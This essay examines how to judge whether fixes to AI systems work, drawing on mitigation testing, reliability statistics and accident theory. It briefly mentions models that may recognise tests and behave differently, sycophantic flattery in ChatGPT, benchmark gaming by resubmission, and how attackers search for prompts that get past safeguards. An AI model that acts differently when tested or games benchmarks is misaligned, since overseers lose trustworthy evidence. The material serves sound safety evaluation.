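Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish test results from both before and after mitigation. Tests before mitigation measure what a model can do without its safeguards, and tests afterwards measure whether the safeguards work. When the researchers compared companies' practices in July 2025, they found that OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only pre-mitigation results for its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5.

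They illustrated the point with four models. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge from its answers to chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
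| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Although the last three models look equally safe in the right-hand column alone, o1 had considerably more knowledge, so its safeguards were preventing more harm and their failure would matter more. In unlearning terms, the first column indicates how much knowledge is suppressed but still in the model. Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to test models without safeguards, so that the "before" figure does not have to come from the company.

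Results from before and after a fix are comparable only if the company counts them in the same way. *Second Key Update*, an international review of AI safety (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reports that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 52% of the time. A company that counted single attempts could describe the same safeguard as 93% effective. It could also make a useless fix appear to cut the success rate from 52% to 7% by measuring success over ten attempts before the fix and over one attempt afterwards.

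In November, Anthropic made a similar point about its own announcements. When it calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built, and "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises publishing the uncertainty in the results and enough detail about the set-up for others to repeat the test.

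Testing without safeguards is risky, as the incidents of 2026 showed. The Hugging Face attack, the four incidents that Anthropic found and the British one all happened during hacking evaluations with some of the normal safeguards switched off. A company that wants to measure dangerous behaviour before fixing it has to let the behaviour happen, so it needs a test environment that really is closed.

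### Why companies hold details back

The best reason for keeping a weakness secret is that describing it can help attackers before everyone has repaired it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, Altman said that OpenAI would be as open as it could, but that it was up to other companies to disclose the weaknesses OpenAI's agents had found in their systems. The reason for secrecy is much weaker once users have installed a patch.

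Saying nothing about a flaw can also leave people exposed. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, but they didn't know it was a security problem and released a new version only after OpenAI told them what the flaw allowed.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, which is why OpenAI removed details of its model's training from METR's investigation. SB 53 lets companies redact the safety documents it requires them to publish in order to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe the nature of what they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Another reason to keep the tests themselves private is that later models may learn from published ones.

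None of these reasons prevents a company from stating whether it reproduced the original failure, how many times it tried to cause the failure again after the fix, how often it succeeded, and who else checked. This information would be of very little use to an attacker or a competitor. Where the details are sensitive, METR's November terms are a workable compromise, because readers at least learn when a conclusion rests on information they can't see.

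## How much the past record and a quiet period prove

When a company doesn't publish how it tested a fix, outsiders can still look at how similar claims have turned out and wait to see whether the failure comes back. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but their strength is easy to misjudge.

### Normal accidents

Complex technologies keep failing in ways their makers did not foresee, so it seems reasonable to doubt any new claim that one has been repaired. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave this argument its best-known form after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, sorts systems by two properties. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not understand in time. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble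 in one part spreads quickly to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow argued that small failures in such a system will eventually combine into a large one, however hard people try to prevent it. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, although it may be very rare.

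At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong at once. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a failure in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of them separately, but together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half of the reactor's core melted.

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that each added safeguard makes a system more complex and may create a new kind of accident. Tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe a more direct case from the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

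A safeguard can also make people take more risks. The space shuttle Challenger had a second set of rubber seals in case the first set failed. This helped convince managers that they could launch in cold weather, but the second set failed along with the first. Hospital staff in Yakima made a similar mistake when they ruled out an overdose partly because the Therac-25 had new safety devices.

Some AI failures fit Perrow's description of accidents caused by parts of a system interacting in unexpected ways. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses when a new way of predicting traffic activated an old rule about keeping out of the way. A fix is another change to such a system, so it can also interact unexpectedly with the other parts.

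### Replies to Perrow

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the best of them as "nearly error free". The researchers credited technical skill, constant attention to small problems and letting the people closest to the work make decisions. If they are right, a company with good enough habits could avoid normal accidents, and its repairs would deserve more trust.

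Nancy Leveson, who also investigated the Therac-25, thinks both sides are mistaken. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow's categories predict accidents badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, but airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He put mining and most manufacturing in safer groups, yet mines and oil refineries have poor records. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also notes criticism that Perrow's book attributes too much to technology.

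The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their studies can't show that the habits they observed caused those records. The organisations also had unusually stable technology, which their staff understood almost completely. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and it was safe partly because its designers had made it what Perrow calls loosely coupled, by keeping aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes.

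Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that backup parts can make a system more dangerous, but they reject the conclusion that accidents are therefore inevitable. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or limit the damage. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. The Therac-25's pulse circuit similarly protected patients without anyone having to find every software fault.

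Leveson's view seems the most useful for judging a fix, because it focuses on the particular design. The research on reliable organisations gives little reassurance about AI companies, which constantly change their products and understand them far less well than an air traffic controller understands the airspace. Perrow's theory gives a reason to look for unexpected interactions after a fix, but it doesn't show that any particular fix has failed.

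### The fixes nobody remembers

History also makes repairs look worse than they are, because failed ones are much more memorable. People still write about the Comet's first modifications because another aircraft crashed afterwards. Successful repairs usually go unreported because nothing further happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies make 1,000 fixes and 850 of them work. If newspapers report on 100 of the 150 failures but only 10 of the successes, about 91% of the fixes readers hear about will have failed, compared with 15% of all fixes.

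The same bias affects explanations of accidents. Perrow observed that investigators blame the conditions they find at a plant after an accident, but nobody inspects the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Hindsight makes this worse. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic leak there. They returned after the leak, concluded that an accident had been bound to happen, and fined the company.

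To measure how often fixes fail, researchers need a sample drawn from all fixes. Yin and colleagues used one for large operating systems and found that roughly 15 to 24% of the fixes were faulty, so most fixes worked, as far as anyone had noticed.

The last qualification matters because a record can also look too good. Hundreds of chemical plants that could have caused a disaster like the one in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, had operated for decades without causing one. But the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential. A catastrophe also requires the right wind, people nearby and no warning, and at least one of these was missing each time. Someone who counted only disasters would have concluded that the plants controlled their chemicals well. For the same reason, a company's record of near misses and alarms can be more informative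 than its record of serious incidents.

A fault can persist for years without causing a disaster. Dulac and colleagues write that NASA knew for two decades that foam was breaking off the space shuttle's external fuel tank during launch, and that every attempt to fix this failed. Most flights still returned safely, but in 2003 foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return.

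AI companies have some advantages over the engineers who repaired the Comet. They can restore an old version within a day, as OpenAI did, run thousands of tests overnight, and send a correction to every user almost at once. But a bad correction spreads just as fast, retraining can bring an old failure back, and nobody can inspect a model's weights to confirm that a fault has gone. Yin and colleagues measured how often fixes to operating systems fail, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI. Based on ordinary software, an 80% chance that a fix works is a reasonable starting guess, but evidence about a particular fix should quickly outweigh it.

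### Ten thousand clean prompts

Suppose a company gives its repaired chatbot 10,000 prompts of the kind that used to cause a failure, and the failure never appears. This limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

Let *p* be the chance of failure on each prompt, and assume that the prompts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on another. The chance of passing one prompt is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* prompts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits the result, choose the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

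(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles 10,000 test prompts without a failure, the statisticians' rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 0.03% also depends on how likely the fix was to work in the first place, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

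OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each sent one message a week of the kind tested, even a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 360,000 failures a week. If only one user in a thousand sent such a message, there would still be 360. The true number could be zero in both cases, but the test can't show whether it is. To rule out an average of more than one failure a week in the first case, the company would need to test 3.6 billion prompts without a failure.

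Small tests provide much weaker evidence. The clinic in Hamilton treated six more patients without trouble on the day its Therac-25 gave an overdose. The approximation is poor for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%, meaning the machine could have been harming more than one patient in three.

A test that finds a failure can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound is about 3/*n* with no failures in *n* prompts, 4.7/*n* with one, and 6.3/*n* with two. A company that reports one failure in 10,000 prompts can still claim a rate below 0.05%. If it corrects that one answer and reports the other 9,999 as a clean run, it leaves out the most informative result.

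Rare failures take a lot of testing to rule out. If a chatbot went wrong once in 10,000 prompts before the fix, a useless fix would still pass a test of 10,000 prompts 37% of the time. The company would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. If failures are spread randomly over time, a quiet period has to last about three times the old average gap between failures to provide the same evidence.

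### Three quiet months

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, can combine a quiet period with what people already believed about the fix. Suppose someone thinks a fix has an 80% chance of working, and three months then pass without a failure. How much this should change their belief depends on how likely a failure would have been in those months if the fix had not worked.

First, suppose a fix that didn't work would lead to a visible failure about once a month. Over three months we would expect three failures, and if they occur at random, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Out of 100 such fixes, 80 work and lead to no failures, and of the 20 that don't work, only about one leads to no visible failures in that time. So about 80 of the 81 fixes with no visible failures work, and the person should be about 99% confident that the fix worked.

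If a failed fix led to a failure only once every ten months on average, we would expect 0.3 failures in the same three months, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻⁰·³, or 74%. About 15 of the 20 failed fixes would then show no failures, so 80 of the 95 fixes with no failures would be ones that work. The person's confidence would rise only from 80% to 84%.

In general, if the starting belief is *P* and we would expect *m* failures from a failed fix during the quiet period, the new belief is

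*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) e⁻ᵐ)

| Belief beforehand that the fix works | After three quiet months, if a failed fix would show once a month | After three quiet months, if it would show once in ten months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 57% |
| 80% | 99% | 84% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 96% |

A quiet period after a fix should nearly convince even a sceptic if the failure used to be frequent, but it leaves people believing roughly what they believed before if the failure was rare. For the rare failure, it would take about 32 quiet months to raise someone's confidence that the fix worked from 80% to 99%.

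Usually nobody knows how often the failure would appear if the fix hadn't worked. If the two rates are equally likely, the 80% rises to 91% after three quiet months, and almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the failure persists at the lower rate. A quiet period is therefore good evidence that a fix did something about a frequent failure, but weak evidence that it removed the failure rather than making it rarer. Suppression often only makes a failure rarer. A filter that catches nine failures in ten would turn a monthly failure into one that appears every ten months, and three quiet months would do little to distinguish that from removal.

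The calculation also assumes that people notice failures. If they notice only one in ten, they will see a monthly failure about once every ten months.

### Waymo's months without a citation

In November 2026 Waymo said that it had received no citations over school buses since March. Between late November and mid-January, Austin's school district had recorded about one violation per school week. There were roughly twenty school weeks from the end of March to early November. If violations had continued at that rate and half had led to citations, Waymo could have expected about ten citations in Austin alone. The chance of receiving none would have been about 1 in 22,000.

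Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that something changed, but the cars may not have become better at recognising and obeying a stopped bus. They may have met fewer school buses, for example because Waymo changed their routes or hours, or the police may have become less likely to issue citations. Violations may also be continuing at a lower rate. By the rule of three, no citations in twenty weeks is compatible with an average of up to three per twenty weeks, or about one every seven school weeks.

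The starting date also matters, because any system that fails occasionally has a clean record since its last failure. Waymo's count starts about four months after the company finished installing the recall remedy, so the count is weak evidence about the remedy.

To improve on these rough estimates, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses with active signals the cars encountered each month, before and after each software change. The upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.3% after 1,000 encounters without a violation, and 0.003% after 100,000. Outsiders would also need to know how many of those buses had working cameras, and how many violations Waymo found in its cars' own recordings, whether or not the police issued a citation.

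It is also unclear which violations came from the fault that Waymo said it had fixed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a cautious way to handle this. If a vehicle has failed twice and nobody knows which of two kinds each failure was, the assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination and reports the lowest. For Waymo, this would mean allowing that the same fault may have caused some of the later violations.

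### Why long testing is never quite enough

Engineers had studied this problem thoroughly before it arose with chatbots. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much a long run without failures proves about software that must almost never fail. For example, rules for airliners called for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is not an absurd demand, since it still allows about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

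They first considered an observer who knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, a rate of λ failures per hour gets a weight of *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). A program with that rate will survive another *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible rates gives

chance of surviving another *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

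When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of doing so for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already watched it run that long without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

This formula gives a much gloomier answer for a fix than the earlier example did. After three quiet months, the chance of another quiet year is 3/(3 + 12), or 20%. The answers differ because the person in the earlier example started out thinking there was an 80% chance that the failure had gone for good, while Littlewood and Strigini's observer considers only programs that will fail eventually. The quiet period is the same for both, so evidence about the fix itself, such as whether the company found the cause, has to settle most of the disagreement.

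Littlewood and Strigini accepted that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer with some faith in the developers. In their example, this observer watches the program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and then gives it a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that figure, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

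Testing also becomes less productive as a program improves. Littlewood and Strigini used a standard model to estimate the average time between failures in one military command system as engineers corrected the faults they found. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, this average grew to 3.6 times its earlier value, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

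### Faults that show once in 5,000 years

Littlewood and Strigini cite E. N. Adams's 1984 study of large software systems, published in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. About a third of the faults in those systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A single customer could use such a program for a lifetime and never encounter one of these faults. But if a million computers run it continuously, each fault will cause about 200 errors a year. Many people also use the same AI model, so a fault that any one user is very unlikely to encounter may affect someone every day. This gives AI companies an unusual chance to find rare faults, if they collect and examine reports of failures.

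Adams's results also give a reason not to fix every fault. Most of the benefit came from removing a small number of faults that appeared early and caused frequent failures. A fix for a rare fault helps almost nobody and may introduce a new fault that affects many people. In some large systems, the average fix eventually did as much harm as good. Adams therefore concluded that a typical customer using a program that had been in use for a long time would do better to leave most newly found faults alone until they caused that customer trouble. This advice doesn't suit security flaws, because attackers can deliberately trigger a fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years.

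According to Littlewood and Strigini, most mathematical models of how software improves assumed that every fix worked. They saw this as a serious gap for dangerous systems, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. A program that failed once a year might fail every day after a repair. Developers can't trust the new version as much as the old one without some reason to think the fix introduced nothing worse, and running the new version for a long time seemed the only way to find out.

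Retraining makes this a constant problem for AI. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, observe that driverless cars change continuously and that repeating a large test programme for every version looks too expensive. If a company replaces a model every month and counts only the current version's record, it will never have more than a month of evidence.

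### Using the record from before a fix

Discarding a system's past record after a change is too strict, because most changes don't make a system worse. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, worked out how much the old version's record can count towards confidence in the new one. One of their examples is a system identical to its predecessor except that engineers have removed some known defects. In their notation, φ is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. It should depend on how often similar fixes have made things worse.

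An incomplete fix with no side effects still counts as "no worse", so φ can be higher than the chance that a fix fully works. In Li and Paxson's study of security patches, about 7% of fixes were incomplete and about 5% broke something else, which would suggest a φ of around 95% for similar patches.

Salako and colleagues also have the assessor state only a few starting beliefs that the evidence supports. Their method then finds the least favourable complete set of starting beliefs consistent with those few, because choosing a complete set for convenience can produce confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

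They illustrate this with fatal car crashes. American drivers have about one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a new driverless car would need 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also note that showing very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. But if the engineers already have good reason to be 90% confident that their car is 100 times safer than American drivers, they need only 75.5 million miles, about a quarter of the distance. In the least favourable case, the other 10% is the chance that the car is only just too dangerous, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. Such a car would have about a 47% chance of completing 75.5 million miles without a fatal crash, so a clean record of that length raises the engineers' confidence from 90% to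 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47), or about 95%.

A clean record for the previous version can reduce the distance further, sometimes to zero. With φ at 95%, this record generally helped most when the old version had driven between ten million and a billion miles. With φ at 80%, below the 90% confidence in the design, the claim of improvement did not reduce the distance.

Surprisingly, an even longer record for the old version eventually made it harder to trust the new one. If the old version drives many billions of miles without a fatal crash, it must be close to perfect. The assessor has put the chance that the new version is worse at 5%, but has not said that this chance is lower when the old version is excellent. In the least favourable case, the change has spoiled a near-perfect version. Salako and colleagues argue that "the new version is probably no worse" sounds precise but leaves out whether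 a change for the worse is less likely when the old version is excellent. A company that relies on such a claim should also explain why the change could not have done serious damage.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, accept that nobody can show before wide use that a driverless car is as safe as a good human driver. They instead look for a lower but still useful degree of confidence from the car's safe operation so far. This suits a gradual release, in which a company exposes few people to a repaired system until the system has a longer record.

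### When clean results mislead

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its setting, and that the same operating system may fail much more often at one site than at another. Suppose a company tests 10,000 prompts without a failure, of which 9,900 are ordinary questions and 100 come from people in distress. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% overall but 3% for people in distress. If people in distress later send a fifth of all messages, the overall failure rate could be 0.6%, twenty times the original bound, even though the model has not changed.

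The prompts also have to be independent. If a company makes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and the rewordings of each original nearly always pass or fail together, the test gives little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation instead of assuming it. If a model can recognise tests, even a huge number of independent prompts may show only how it behaves when it detects a test.

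Attackers violate the assumptions more thoroughly because they choose prompts to cause failures. If one random prompt in 100,000 gets past a safeguard, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss the weakness 90% of the time. Someone who can automatically try 300,000 has about a 95% chance of finding a prompt that works, and a skilled attacker will need fewer because they can learn from each failed attempt. Once the attacker publishes the prompt, other people can use it, and harmful answers can rise from almost none to thousands a day. The number of prompts that caused no failure therefore matters less here than how hard capable people have tried to break the fix.

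Even a well-chosen set of test cases becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between fixes. If 20 useless fixes each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A company that tries all 20 and announces only one that passed could truthfully report that its fix passed a test with a 5% error rate. The AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' study exploited such luck by resubmitting the same training method in the hope of a higher score.

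*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) is about AI agents that repeatedly change themselves and reuse the same benchmark to decide which changes to keep. For pass/fail tests, it focuses on the tasks whose result changed. Suppose a fix makes an agent pass 12 tasks it previously failed and fail 3 it previously passed. If the fix had no real effect, each of the 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a result at least this good would occur about 1.8% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single fix. If a company tried 20 fixes and picked the best, it would need a result with a probability below 0.25%, such as 14 improvements out of 15, to keep its overall error rate at 5%. It could also choose the best fix on the old tasks and test only that one on new tasks, where only one fix could pass by luck.
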